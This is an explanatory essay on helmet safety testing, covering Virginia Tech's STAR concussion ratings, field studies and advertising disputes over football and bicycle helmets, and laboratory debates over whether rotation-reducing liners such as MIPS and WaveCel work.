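The lab calls its score STAR, short for Summation of Tests for the Analysis of Risk. Technicians hit a helmet in several places and at several strengths. For each kind of impact, the engineers estimate the exposure *E*, which is how many such impacts a player takes in a season, and the probability *R* that one of them causes a concussion. They multiply the two and add up the results:

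STAR = Σ *E* × *R*.

The total is the number of concussions they expect one player to suffer in a season, so a lower score is better.

In the first football version, technicians dropped helmets from five heights onto four places, and *R* depended only on peak g. Rowson, Rowson and Duma (2015), in *Hockey STAR*, added rotational acceleration and published all the numbers for three sample helmets. They based the exposure on data from sensors in players' helmets. The median player took 287 head impacts a season in men's college hockey, 170 in women's and 223 in boys' youth hockey. The average of the three is 227. The lab's pendulum strikes the front, side, back and top of the helmet at 3, 4.6 and 6.1 m/s. The engineers matched its readings to those from the ice to divide the 227 impacts among the twelve combinations of location and speed.

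The risk curve came from high school and college football players who had also worn sensors. For a linear acceleration of *a* g and a rotational acceleration of *α* rad/s², it is

*R* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = −10.2 + 0.0433*a* + 0.000873*α* − 0.00000092*aα*.

The gentlest blow to the front of "helmet A" produced 64 g and 2,154 rad/s². So *z* is −10.2 + 2.77 + 1.88 − 0.13, or about −5.68, which gives a concussion risk of 0.34 per cent. A player takes 62.9 such blows a season, so this condition adds 0.213 expected concussions. The other eleven conditions bring the total to 7.1. Grouping the results by speed shows where the three helmets differ.

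| Speed of impact | Impacts per season | Hockey helmet A | Hockey helmet B | Football helmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 211.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 4.6 m/s | 12.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| 6.1 m/s | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| STAR score | 227 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 1.2 |

At the highest speed, the two hockey helmets perform almost equally badly, with a concussion risk above 80 per cent wherever the pendulum strikes. Nearly all of helmet A's advantage comes from milder blows, so a laboratory that tested only severe impacts would barely detect it. The football helmet does better at every speed because its padding is much thicker. It would earn five stars under the hockey thresholds, while neither hockey helmet would earn any.

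The totals are implausibly high as counts of injuries. The engineers meant the score to include undiagnosed concussions, and they assumed that doctors diagnose only one in ten. Even on that assumption, a score of 7.1 implies seven diagnosed concussions a season for every ten players. In a college football study the lab published in 2014, doctors diagnosed 64 concussions among 1,833 players.

The lab puts more weight on ratios, such as its estimate that helmet A's wearers would have 44.6 per cent fewer concussions than helmet B's. If the curve makes every risk five times too high, that ratio stays the same. But an error in the curve's steepness would change the ratio, and the curve is very steep. When the pendulum hit the front of helmet A at 4.6 m/s instead of 3, the acceleration rose from 64 to 108 g and the risk rose about seventeenfold.

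Unlike the threshold model, a risk curve has no level below which every helmet counts as equally safe. *The Virginia Tech Response* (Rowson and Duma, 2012) gives the curve for the original football ratings as *R* = 1 / (1 + e^(9.805 − 0.051*a*)), where *R* is the risk of concussion and *a* is the head acceleration in g. It also reports 32 diagnosed concussions in college players, with an average acceleration of 105 g. At 105 g the curve gives a risk of only about 1.2 per cent, because players take many blows of that size without a diagnosed concussion. A researcher who studied only the concussions would miss those blows and greatly overestimate the risk from each one.

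### Riding helmets and ordinary falls

The lab has since rated helmets for cycling, snow sports and several other activities, and its horse riding results are directly relevant to the argument over stiff motorcycle helmets. Its researchers studied more than 100 videos of riders falling, measured how hard the ground was at riding events and recreated the falls at two speeds. Virginia Tech (2022) announced ratings for 40 models, all of a kind that must pass a safety standard before sale. Two earned five stars, eleven earned four and 27 earned three or fewer. The two five-star helmets cost $460 and $58.

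Stefan Duma, who helped create the ratings, said the standards typically use severe impacts, but many riders fall at lower speeds and "many helmets are too stiff to effectively cushion those softer impacts". Dexter Ford had said much the same about Snell's motorcycle helmets in 2005. The announcement does not include how many of the 40 were too stiff. The lab also measured accelerations, not injuries, so Edward Becker's objection to Ford's test applies here too. But the two five-star helmets had passed a severe certification test and also did well in the lab's milder ones, so makers of riding helmets, at least, can protect against milder impacts without giving up protection in severe ones.

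### Two Riddell helmets

Two Riddell football helmets offered the best chance to check a STAR prediction. The VSR4 was an old design that many college players still wore. The Revolution, introduced around 2000, had a larger shell and 40 per cent thicker foam. Virginia Tech gave the VSR4 one star and the Revolution four, and predicted that players in the Revolution would have 54 per cent fewer concussions. Three sets of field data bear on that figure.

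| Players | Compared with the Revolution | Reduction in concussions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,141 in high schools | Various older helmets | 31% |
| Virginia Tech's own team, 2003–2011 | VSR4 | 85% |
| 1,833 at eight colleges, 2005–2010 | VSR4 | 54% |

Micky Collins and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center published the high school study in 2006. Of the players in Revolution helmets, 5.3 per cent had a concussion, compared with 7.6 per cent of the others. Those percentages correspond to about 62 and 74 players, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative reduction is wide, at roughly 4 to 50 per cent. The researchers did not record how old the other helmets were or how many blows each player took, so some of the difference may have come from worn padding or harder play.

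Rowson and Duma avoided both problems by studying their own university's players. Every player got a new helmet, one physician made every diagnosis, and sensors recorded 153,486 impacts. The 85 per cent reduction was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), so the true effect could be much smaller.

In *Can helmet design reduce the risk of concussion in football?* (2014), Rowson, Duma and colleagues combined sensor data from eight college teams. Players in the VSR4 had 27 concussions in 322,725 impacts, and those in the Revolution had 37 in 958,719. The rate per impact was 53.9 per cent lower in the Revolution, and Duma called the match with the prediction "excellent validation". The closeness of the match was mostly luck, because the confidence interval runs from 24 to 72 per cent. The new data were also not fully independent, because Virginia Tech was one of the eight teams, and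 some of the same players probably contributed to the 85 per cent figure and perhaps to the risk curve behind the prediction.

The 54 per cent reduction also depends on counting concussions per impact. Counted per player, concussions fell from 4.47 to 2.82 per cent, a 37 per cent reduction whose confidence interval just includes no effect. The figures differ because players wearing the Revolution had more recorded impacts each. Mike Oliver of NOCSAE told the youth sports website MomsTEAM that the sensor company, Simbex, uses its own algorithm to discard some readings, and that the study didn't report how many Simbex had discarded for each helmet. If Simbex discarded a larger share for one model, the 54 per cent figure would be wrong, but the 37 per cent figure would not change.

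Despite these doubts, the Revolution very probably prevented some concussions that the VSR4 would not have. The results of all the studies favour it, and thicker foam is a plausible reason. The hardest 1 per cent of blows were milder in the Revolution for players in all seven positions, by 13 g for offensive linemen and 2.5 g for defensive backs. But comparing a one-star helmet with a four-star one provides no evidence that a five-star helmet would prevent more concussions.

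Another study from the same period seemed to contradict these results. McGuine, Hetzel and colleagues (2014), in *Protective equipment and player characteristics associated with the incidence of sport-related concussion*, followed 2,081 high school players over two seasons. Concussions affected 9.1 per cent of players in Riddell helmets, 8.7 per cent in Schutt and 9.2 per cent in Xenith, and the helmet's age made no difference. NOCSAE cited the study against the star ratings, but the study compared brands, and each brand sold both better and worse models. If the mix was similar across brands, their average concussion rates would be equal even if the star ratings were perfectly accurate.

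The finding on age is more awkward for the lab, because newer helmets tended to have better designs. The study also shows that equipment comparisons can mislead. Players with custom mouth guards had a 69 per cent higher rate of concussion than players with generic ones. Custom guards are unlikely to cause concussions, so the players who bought them probably differed in other ways, such as how they played or how readily they reported symptoms. Players who choose a particular helmet may differ in the same ways.

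### Riddell's 31 per cent

Riddell began advertising the high school result long before the other studies appeared. It said that the Revolution reduced the risk of concussion by 31 per cent, and made the same claim for helmets that weren't in the study. Deubert and colleagues point out that 31 per cent is the relative reduction and that the absolute reduction was 2.3 percentage points. At that rate, about 43 players would have to wear the new helmet to prevent one concussion. Collins and his co-authors had also written that their sample was too small for a more conclusive statement.

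Senator Tom Udall's office complained that Riddell had paid for the study and that a Riddell employee had co-written it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, investigated and found that the study "did not prove" that the helmets reduced concussions by 31 per cent. It imposed no penalty because Riddell had already dropped the figure. Riddell said it dropped the figure because the older helmets in the comparison had largely left the market. The FTC closed its inquiries into Schutt and Xenith at the same time, according to Truth in Advertising, a group that tracks misleading advertisements.

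The courts didn't settle the question either. When Riddell sued Schutt over patents, Schutt counterclaimed that Riddell's advertising was false. A federal court in Wisconsin rejected the counterclaim because Riddell's claim was not "literally false". Consumers also sued. Courts found twice that the figure could mislead if Riddell used it for helmets outside the study, but the plaintiffs dropped a combined case in 2017, as Truth in Advertising's *Riddell Revolution Football Helmets* records.

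The FTC's conclusion does not conflict with the later evidence that the Revolution worked, because an advertiser needs proof for the number it prints, and one study with an uncertain result was not enough. Riddell's only penalty was having to stop making a claim it had already dropped. By 2014 its head of research was leaving concussions to "the medical researchers" and promising only to reduce the forces on a player's head. Star ratings helped makers in this position because they could advertise an outside laboratory's high rating without making a medical claim themselves.

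### What critics said about the stars

NOCSAE objected to the ratings for years. NOCSAE (2014) said scientific evidence did not support the claim that any brand or model was better at reducing concussions, even though the eight-college study had appeared four months earlier. Oliver warned that people were misreading five stars as a promise. He thought exaggerated faith in helmets drew attention away from tackling technique and rule enforcement, which he said would reduce concussions faster and by more.

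Some makers agreed, including Schutt, which had the two highest-rated helmets of 2014. Its chief executive, Robert Erb, called it "irresponsible" to tell people that a five-star helmet made a concussion less likely. Erb had legal as well as scientific reasons for caution after the FTC's inquiry and the lawsuits against Riddell.

NOCSAE's main technical objection was that the lab measured linear acceleration but not rotation. Rowson and Duma replied that a helmet that reduces one nearly always reduces the other. They also said they were working to add rotation, but Straus found in *Virginia Tech STAR Ratings For Football Helmets* that the football ratings still lacked it in September 2016. The lab revised those ratings in 2018, and its later football tests measure both. NOCSAE had little standing to object, because its own limit on rotation took effect even later.

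A recent study suggests that the original choice was less of a mistake than NOCSAE thought. ABC News' *Hits to center of head are more predictive of concussions for athletes* (2026) reports that researchers used mouthguard sensors to record about 3,800 impacts to 203 athletes. Linear acceleration predicted the 47 concussions better than rotational acceleration did. With so few concussions, the ranking could still change, and the study doesn't show that rotation is harmless.

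NOCSAE also pointed out that the lab had tested only large adult helmets, and the lab agreed that nobody should apply the results to children. The lab published separate youth football ratings in 2019. Another complaint was that technicians had left the inflatable fitting pads in some helmets empty, against the manufacturers' instructions. Oliver said this would distort the results of low-speed impacts, which have the greatest weight in the exposure figures.

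The two sides also disagreed about whether the results were repeatable. NOCSAE said in 2013 that Xenith's X2 had risen from three stars to five on a retest without any change in design. Duma replied that the new version had much more padding. He said the lab retested samples of every model each year, and that the materials had clearly changed in helmets that lost stars. If he was right, the retests had caught real changes in production that a buyer couldn't see.

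NOCSAE's best argument was that an independent review, whose author it didn't name, had found no statistically significant difference between helmets with three, four and five stars. The lab's own advice to buy any helmet with four or five stars suggests that it didn't think the fifth star mattered much either. But it mattered to buyers. Oliver told the *New York Times* in July 2014 that school athletic directors were ordering 500 five-star helmets at a time, and that parents were refusing to accept four stars.

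One critic of the ratings had a financial tie to the helmet maker Xenith. In 2012 Albert King of Wayne State University wrote to the journal that had published the STAR method, arguing that the helmet sensors were prone to large errors and that a rating that ignored head rotation could harm players. According to Rowson and Duma, who obtained emails under freedom of information law, King had signed a contract to criticise the method for Xenith at $400 an hour, and at first told the journal's editor that nobody had paid him for the letter. He later disclosed that Xenith had asked him for a paid review. In the emails, he declined payment and suggested a donation to his university.

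King's letter did identify a wrong equation in the paper, as Rowson and Duma admitted. They also corrected a misprinted coefficient, but neither error affected the ratings. They cited tests commissioned by the National Football League (NFL) in which the sensors' readings closely tracked those of a dummy head, and said they had no funding from helmet makers. The eight-college study that followed had several co-authors with a financial interest in the sensors, and NOCSAE, which later criticised the study, had paid for part of it.

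### Soft covers in the laboratory and on the field

Because the risk curve is steep, a small reduction in acceleration can produce a large predicted benefit. Soft helmet covers are a good test of whether players get that benefit. The best-known cover is the Guardian Cap. High school players use the XT model, about 1.5 cm thick, and the NFL uses the NXT, about 2.5 cm thick.

In *How Shell Add-On Products Influence Varsity Football Helmet Performance?*, Virginia Tech's engineers tested the NXT and XT shell add-ons on two helmets. The NXT reduced linear acceleration by 7.9 per cent and rotational acceleration by 14.1 per cent. When the engineers put each reading into the risk curve, those modest changes became a 34.1 per cent reduction in concussion risk, compared with 15.5 per cent for the XT. Neither reduction in risk was statistically significant, partly because the results varied so much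 between helmets. The XT cut the modelled risk by 52.8 per cent on a Riddell SpeedFlex and by 0.8 per cent on a Schutt F7.

*The association between Guardian Cap use during practices and sport-related concussion risk* (Hammer, Mosiman and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the Guardian Cap XT reduced concussions among 2,610 players at 41 Wisconsin high schools during the 2023 season. Just over half wore the cap in practice. Athletic trainers recorded 33 practice concussions among players with the cap and 31 among those without. After adjusting for differences between schools, the risk with the cap was 1.04 times the risk without it.

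This result doesn't prove that the caps don't work, though it is often taken that way. The confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.86, so the cap could have prevented four in ten practice concussions, or the players who wore it could have had nearly twice as many. A reduction of 15.5 per cent, as in the laboratory, would be too small for a study of this size to detect. The schools also chose whether to use the caps. Players from the cap group had slightly more concussions in games too, where nobody wore one, so they may already have been at higher risk. The study does make it unlikely that the XT halves concussions.

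The NFL has required the thicker Guardian Cap, the NXT, in contact practices for some positions since 2022, and now exempts only quarterbacks, kickers and punters. ABC News' *More NFL players are wearing Guardian Caps during games* (2026) describes a study from August 2025 in which practice concussions were 54 to 62 per cent lower when the league required the caps. According to the study, the padding could not account for the whole reduction. In Virginia Tech's tests, the modelled risk fell by 62.8 per cent when both the helmet and the pendulum that struck it had an NXT cover. The similarity between these results is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because nobody knows how much of the league's reduction came from the caps.

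Chris Nowinski, who runs the Concussion & CTE Foundation, told the Associated Press that the caps had "never been shown to reduce concussions". Allen Sills, the NFL's chief medical officer, said a 50 per cent reduction was "pretty hard to ignore". Nowinski is right that no study has isolated the cap's effect, but Sills can still reasonably require a light cover that may help, as long as players don't hit harder because they feel safer. About 20 to 25 players now choose to wear one in games, and several said they do so because it couldn't hurt.

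### From 167 five-star helmets to 38

Virginia Tech publishes its test methods so that makers can test prototypes before they sell a helmet, and makers have done so successfully. Only one football helmet earned five stars in 2011, but 12 had by 2014. When the lab first rated bicycle helmets in 2018, four of 30 earned five stars. By July 2025, 167 of 272 had. Rowson, Begonia and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Virginia Tech Helmet Ratings Memorandum* that the five-star label had "become diluted" and announced stricter thresholds for three kinds of helmet.

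| | Models rated | Five-star threshold, old → new | Five-star models, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 272 | 14.0 → 10.1 | 167 → 38 |
| Adult ("varsity") football | 35 | 10.0 → 1.8 | 33 → 11 |
| Youth football | 36 | 5.0 → 1.7 | 26 → 6 |

The lab derived the new thresholds from the helmets it had already rated. A model needed a score in the better half to earn four stars, and a score closer to the best helmet's than to the median helmet's to earn five. For scores worse than the median, the lab marked off equal steps for three, two, one and zero stars.

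The old football ratings hid very large differences between helmets. The new thresholds imply that the best adult helmet scored about 0.4, but under the old ones a helmet scoring just under 10 also got five stars. By the lab's own measure, the second helmet would allow more than twenty times as many concussions as the first. Under the new thresholds, two adult football helmets dropped from five stars to none, although the helmets themselves had not changed. Before then, parents who insisted on five stars could have bought either one, believing it was among the best.

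In Virginia Tech's *Helmet Lab updates its rating system for football and bicycle helmets*, lab director Steve Rowson compared the change to car safety ratings, which "raise the bar as cars get safer". The comparison is fair, and a rating is of little use to buyers when nearly every product gets the top score. But the stars now describe a helmet's standing among its rivals on 7 July 2025 rather than a fixed level of protection, so a buyer who sees five stars on a box needs to know the year of the rating. Singletracks' *The Virginia Tech Helmet Lab just re-calibrated its 5-star safety rating system* found that Fox's $119 Speedframe had dropped from five stars to three while the company's website still advertised five. According to the lab, 138 bicycle helmets had fewer than four stars after the change, up from 39.

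It is harder to say how much safer the new helmets are, because their lower scores come from the same tests that makers used to design them. If those tests resemble real blows closely enough, the lab should want makers to design for them. But the lab's published methods specify where each blow will land, whereas Snell's technicians choose where to strike, looking for weak spots. A maker could therefore improve the tested places more than the rest of the helmet. The studies of the Revolution can't rule this out, because Riddell designed that helmet about a decade before the ratings existed.

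Much of the improvement in bicycle helmets coincided with the spread of MIPS, a low-friction liner that lets the helmet turn slightly around the head. Singletracks found it in eight of the ten top-rated mountain bike helmets in 2020, and it is now also common in cheap models. Some critics say the lab's bicycle test favours MIPS.

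## Rotational impact: how the test rig decides which helmet wins

The dispute over whether Virginia Tech's bicycle test favours MIPS is part of a wider argument about how to reproduce a glancing blow. In most bicycle crashes the head hits the road or a car at an angle, so it spins as well as slowing down. Laboratories measure that spin in different ways, and a liner that reduces it a lot on one rig may make no difference on another.

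### How a glancing blow strains the brain

When a helmet hits the road at an angle, it moves both into the road and along it. The motion into the road crushes the liner, as in a drop test, while the motion along it causes friction between the shell and the rough surface. This friction acts on the outside of the helmet, well away from the centre of the head, so it rotates the helmet and the head inside it.

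Brain tissue strongly resists compression but changes shape easily. If the skull turns suddenly, the brain lags behind and shears, which stretches its nerve fibres. *A New Assessment of Bicycle Helmets* (Abayazid, Ding and colleagues, 2021) notes that computer models show large strains in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and in the sulci, the grooves in the brain's surface.

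A. H. S. Holbourn proposed rotation as a cause of brain injury in the early 1940s, and A. K. Ommaya in 1964 published the first of many papers on rotation and concussion in primates, according to Johnson (2021), a presentation of the Snell Foundation's research. In 1982, Thomas Gennarelli, who later sat on Snell's board, linked rotation to diffuse axonal injury, a more severe and widespread kind of damage to nerve fibres. The usual drop test misses such injuries because it hardly turns the headform.

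A rough calculation shows how much friction between the head and the liner can affect rotational acceleration. *The Influence of Headform Friction and Inertial Properties on Oblique Impact Helmet Testing* (Stark, Begonia and colleagues, 2024) lists a typical headform with a mass of 4.54 kg, a circumference of 59 cm and a moment of inertia (its resistance to turning) of 0.0224 kg m². A liner that slows this headform at 80 g presses on it with about 3,600 newtons. The paper also cites a friction coefficient of about 0.3 for a human head against foam, which would let the liner drag on the head's surface with up to about 1,070 newtons. That force is enough for a rotational acceleration of about 4,500 rad/s², and halving the friction coefficient would halve the acceleration.

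This is only an estimate, because real heads aren't spheres and the liner can also turn the head by pushing off-centre. But it explains why a slippery layer should help, and why the benefit depends on how slippery the headform already is.

### Slip layers and collapsible liners

MIPS, short for Multi-directional Impact Protection System, is sold by a Swedish company of the same name. It is usually a sheet of plastic less than a millimetre thick, tethered inside the helmet so that the helmet can slide 10 to 15 mm around the head. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *MIPS and Rotational Energy Management*, a sceptical account by an American consumer group, traces its spread. One Swedish brand, POC, used MIPS in 2009. Sales grew quickly after a favourable magazine article in 2013, and the helmet maker Bell bought a substantial stake in MIPS the next year. By 2021 MIPS was in 883 models from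 143 brands.

WaveCel replaces the inner part of a helmet's foam with a 15 mm layer of plastic cells, which buckle under a direct blow and fold sideways under a glancing one. Researchers at the Legacy Research Institute in Portland, Oregon, tested prototypes in *Evaluation of a novel bicycle helmet concept in oblique impact testing* (Bliven, Rouhier and colleagues, 2019). The bicycle company Trek sells WaveCel helmets under its Bontrager brand.

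Other makers have their own systems. POC later introduced SPIN, silicone pads that shear sideways, and the American company 6D joins two foam shells with rubber dampers.

### An oblique test, step by step

Snell's laboratory tested anti-rotation helmets with a procedure from the International Motorcycling Federation (FIM), which governs motorcycle racing.

1. The technician coats a smooth metal headform with a thin layer of silicone, so that it grips the helmet more firmly. Inside are three accelerometers and three sensors that measure rotational velocity. There is no neck.
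2. The technician fits the helmet and positions the headform so that the centre of the brow will hit first.
3. The helmeted headform falls at about 8 m/s onto an anvil tilted at 45° and covered with 80-grit sandpaper. It meets the surface with a speed of 5.66 m/s into it and 5.66 m/s along it, much like a rider who falls from 1.65 m while travelling at 20 km/h.
4. The sensors record how the headform slows and spins.
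5. The technician repeats the drop on the side of the helmet, then on a place between the side and the back.

Researchers often convert the spin into a risk of injury. Bliven and her co-authors divided the peak rotational velocity, in radians per second, by 56.45 to get a score called the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC). They then calculated the risk of an AIS 2 brain injury, which they describe as a mild-to-moderate concussion with less than an hour's loss of consciousness:

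*P* = 1 − e^−(BrIC/0.567)^2.84.

A peak angular velocity of 31 rad/s gives a BrIC of 0.55 and a risk of about 60 per cent. At 24 rad/s the risk is about 36 per cent, so cutting the velocity by 23 per cent reduces the risk by two fifths. Like Virginia Tech's concussion curve, the BrIC risk curve magnifies differences between helmets.

### "Up to 48x more effective"

The Portland researchers compared a standard Scott helmet, the same model with MIPS, and the standard model with WaveCel built in. They dropped five helmets of each kind in each of four conditions, always with the front hitting first. The table gives the average predicted risk of concussion.

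| Anvil tilt and speed | Standard | MIPS | WaveCel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, 4.8 m/s | 43% | 29% | 8% |
| 45°, 4.8 m/s | 44% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 60°, 4.8 m/s | 6.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 45°, 6.2 m/s | 59% | 34% | 1.2% |

Head acceleration in the standard helmets never exceeded about 90 g, far below the American limit of 300 g for bicycle helmets, so a straight drop test would not have revealed a 59 per cent risk.

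Trek advertised WaveCel as "up to 48x more effective" than traditional foam helmets at protecting the head in certain accidents. That figure comes from the last row, where the standard helmet's risk is about 48 times WaveCel's, while the ratio in the first row is only about five. Even in the last row, WaveCel cut the measured rotational velocity by a factor of about six and the acceleration by a factor of less than four. The rest of the 48-fold difference comes from the risk curve used to convert those measurements into risk. The ratio is also uncertain, because WaveCel's risk in that condition had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is larger than its average.

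The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, examined the claim (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Trek Narrowly Tailor Helmet Performance Claims to Underlying Study*, 2020). It accepted the study as reliable but saw no evidence that an appreciable number of cyclists would hit their heads at the exact speed and angle that produced the best result. It recommended that Trek drop the claim or disclose the range, and Trek agreed to comply. According to road.cc, a later class action in New York alleged that one or more of the study's authors had a direct financial interest in WaveCel, which Trek licenses exclusively.

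The measured benefit of MIPS also depended on the anvil's angle. MIPS reduced the predicted concussion risk by about a third on the 30° anvil and by nine tenths on the 60° anvil, where more of the helmet's speed was along the surface. But the standard helmet's risk was already low on the 60° anvil, so the largest percentage reduction corresponded to the fewest concussions prevented.

WaveCel beat MIPS in every row, but not everyone ranks it higher. In the institute's *Rotational Injury Mitigation*, Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, cites Virginia Tech's researchers as saying the two are comparable.

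### From large benefits to none

Several other teams have compared helmets with and without anti-rotation systems. Bottlang, Rouhier and colleagues used the Portland rig again in *Impact Performance Comparison of Advanced Bicycle Helmets with Dedicated Rotation-Damping Systems* (2019). In *The effect of the scalp on ... anti-rotational acceleration technologies* (2021), Zouzias, De Bruyne and colleagues covered a headform with pig scalp to imitate human skin. Muzzy and Ching, two members of Snell's board, led a 2018 experiment that dropped a 5 kg weight onto the side of a helmet, and explained its purpose in *Snell officers clarify MIPS testing report* (2021).

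| Tests | Headform | Blow | Change in peak rotational acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliven and colleagues | Dummy head in a stocking, with neck | Drop onto tilted anvil | MIPS: 21–44% lower. WaveCel: 34–73% lower |
| Bottlang and colleagues | Dummy head in a stocking, with neck | Drop onto tilted anvil | MIPS: 22% lower. SPIN: 37% lower. 6D: no significant change |
| Johnson, bicycle helmets | Silicone-coated metal, no neck | Drop onto tilted anvil | 20% lower at the front, almost no change towards the back |
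| Johnson, motorcycle helmets | Silicone-coated metal, no neck | Drop onto tilted anvil | 15–50% lower |
| Johnson, with a wig | Silicone-coated metal and hair, no neck | Drop onto tilted anvil | No real difference |
| Zouzias and colleagues | Dummy head with pig scalp | Impact test with three systems | No statistically significant difference |
| Muzzy and Ching | Dummy head with neck | Falling weight | No significant improvement with MIPS |

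The last result became known as the Snell test that found no benefit from MIPS. Muzzy and Ching objected to that description. Snell, the University of Washington and the helmet maker Specialized had collaborated to find out whether an ordinary drop rig could measure rotation, not to judge MIPS.

Peter Halldin, a co-founder of MIPS, said the result didn't surprise him. His company's own tests with similar equipment had also found no benefit, because a falling weight exerts very little force along the surface of the helmet. Bliven and her colleagues cite reconstructions of real crashes that support him. In these, cyclists' helmets hit cars or roads at an average of 5.5 m/s along the surface and 3.4 m/s into it. Even a 45° anvil, which divides the speed equally between the two directions, produces proportionally less sideways motion. The falling-weight test is therefore of little use for predicting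 how helmets perform in typical bicycle crashes.

Halldin also claimed that more than 17,000 tests had shown all helmets with MIPS to be significantly better than helmets without it. Abayazid and colleagues found less uniform results when they compared 15 models with MIPS to the average of eight conventional helmets. Depending on where the blow landed, between five and eight of the 15 had significantly lower rotational acceleration. None did significantly worse on any measure of rotation. Some of the others may still have been better than the same helmet without MIPS, but the researchers could make that comparison for only a few models.

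### Hair, scalp and rubber skin

Snell's wig result is harder for MIPS to dismiss, because the anvil was the same as in the tests that found a benefit. Johnson concluded that the hair let the helmet slide so freely that the liner made no further difference. Snell told webBikeWorld that the hair was 10 to 15 cm long and that it had tested only five to eight helmets, and warned against treating the result as established fact.

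Halldin said that MIPS had tried wigs too, and that hair reduced rotation in ordinary helmets but helmets with MIPS still worked. He cited Stephanie Bonin, a Canadian researcher who had found a significant reduction from MIPS with or without a wig. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute emphasises the same research group's finding that a stocking or a wig reduced rotation about as much as MIPS did. Both findings can be right, because a rider with long hair already has some of the protection that MIPS offers, so the liner adds less.

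The human scalp also slides over the skull, which may be why adding a pig scalp removed the liners' benefit in Zouzias and colleagues' tests. They suggest that earlier studies exaggerated this benefit. But they tested only three helmet models, and nobody knows how much a glued-on pig scalp behaves like a living person's.

Laboratories don't agree on how slippery a headform should be. Johnson cites 2018 measurements in which a smooth metal headform had half the friction of a cadaver's head, and a bare Hybrid III (the rubber-skinned head of a common crash-test dummy) had two and a half times the cadaver's friction. Stark and colleagues cite later measurements in which the metal headform's friction was close to a human head's. Everyone agrees that the bare Hybrid III has too much friction. The Portland researchers covered theirs with stockings for this reason, so its sticky skin can't explain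 the benefits they found.

Stark and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, then tested how much friction matters. They dropped one model of KASK bicycle helmet on three kinds of headform at 4.8 and 7.3 m/s. Friction accounted for only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in rotational acceleration, while inertia accounted for about half. At the higher speed, rotational acceleration was about 4,500 rad/s² on the metal headform and 8,650 on a Hybrid III with a fabric cap. The helmet would therefore pass a limit of 6,000 rad/s² on the metal headform but fail it on the Hybrid III.

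But the small effect of friction doesn't settle the argument over MIPS. The KASK helmet had no anti-rotation system, so the experiment couldn't measure how friction changes the benefit of one. With only three headforms, the researchers also couldn't fully separate the effect of inertia from that of shape or skin stiffness. The metal headform had 39 to 53 per cent more inertia than the Hybrid III, which isn't enough by itself to halve the reading. They also cite another laboratory's tests of a motorcycle helmet, in which adding rubber to a metal headform raised rotational acceleration in frontal impacts from 2,168 to 9,106 rad/s².

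### Necks, straps and the place of the blow

The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute argues that MIPS does badly when a neck restrains the head, as it does in a real crash. The Portland results contradict this, since the dummy in those tests had a neck and MIPS still reduced rotation in every condition. Snell leaves the neck out of its tests because it assumes the impact ends before the neck and body have much effect.

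A full dummy may behave differently. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested riding helmets by launching a dummy from a sled at 21 km/h, and the MIPS helmets underperformed (Medical Xpress, 2022). One researcher told Horse Sport that they were especially interested in how fast the head turns after it rebounds. A liner could therefore reduce the first jerk of the head and still do badly on their measure.

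Strap tension has received less attention. The institute objects that laboratories fasten the straps too tightly. A loose helmet can slide on the head by itself, so a slip layer should add less. But the straps were also tight in the 2018 falling-weight test, which found no benefit from MIPS, so tight straps alone aren't enough to produce a measured benefit.

Anvil roughness also varies. Abayazid and colleagues used 40-grit sandpaper to represent asphalt, while Snell and the Portland laboratory used finer 80-grit. A surface that grips the shell harder should turn the helmet more, leaving more rotation for an anti-rotation system to reduce.

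Where the blow lands can change which system performs best. In Abayazid and colleagues' tests, MIPS and WaveCel reduced brain strain most when the blow made the head nod, and one of the SPIN helmets reduced it most when the blow tipped the head towards the shoulder. Bottlang and colleagues struck the 6D helmet at a point with no damper, and wrote that a blow over a damper would probably have given a different result. A laboratory that tests only one impact point may rank helmets partly by where their makers put the working parts.

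### Does Virginia Tech's test favour MIPS?

The institute's *Virginia Tech's STAR helmet ratings* argues that the test rig decides which helmet wins. It says the lab uses the same set-up as MIPS: a sticky headform with no neck, a tight strap, and a rough, steeply angled anvil. This set-up holds the helmet to the head more firmly than in real life, so a slip layer has more rotation to reduce. Makers also chose and submitted most of the helmets, many of which had MIPS. The institute still supports the ratings as a useful start.

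The institute's *Virginia Tech and Consumer Reports have updated ratings* (2025) lists 17 models that scored four or five with both organisations, and 15 of them have MIPS or WaveCel in their names. We would expect this if the test favoured such systems, but also if the systems worked.

The lab's friction experiment partly addresses this objection. Covering a bare football headform, a type Virginia Tech has also used for bicycle helmets, with a fabric cap more than halved its friction but lowered rotational acceleration by only about 4 per cent at the higher speed. A helmet doesn't need an expensive liner to rate well either. In 2021 two of the system's developers tested helmets sold in bulk for safety campaigns, and a $6.45 model scored 13.5, which was good enough for five stars at the time but would not be under the stricter 2025 threshold.

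The best evidence for MIPS comes from a different headform. *How Well Do Popular Bicycle Helmets Protect from Different Types of Head Injury?* reports tests of 30 helmets on a new design meant to be more lifelike. The nine most protective helmets all had MIPS, though some other MIPS helmets did less well. In comparisons between versions of the same model with and without it, MIPS reduced rotation. The benefit therefore probably does not come only from a sticky headform, though one could still exaggerate it.

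### Who tests for rotation

FIM's racing rules, which took effect in 2019, were the first helmet standard to include rotation. They limit peak acceleration, HIC, peak rotational acceleration and BrIC. Johnson thinks FIM based the limits on what the best available helmets could do, much as Snively did with the early Snell standards. NOCSAE's rotational limit for football helmets also took effect in 2019.

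The European motorcycle standard followed with ECE 22.06, which came into force in 2021. The oblique test in the previous version, ECE 22.05, measured only how much the shell dragged on a rough surface. In the new test, the laboratory drops the helmet onto a 45° anvil at 8 m/s and measures how the headform turns. ECE 22.06 also raises the top speed of the straight drop to 8.2 m/s and lets the laboratory strike the helmet in more places. Snell added an oblique test to its motorcycle standard for 2025.

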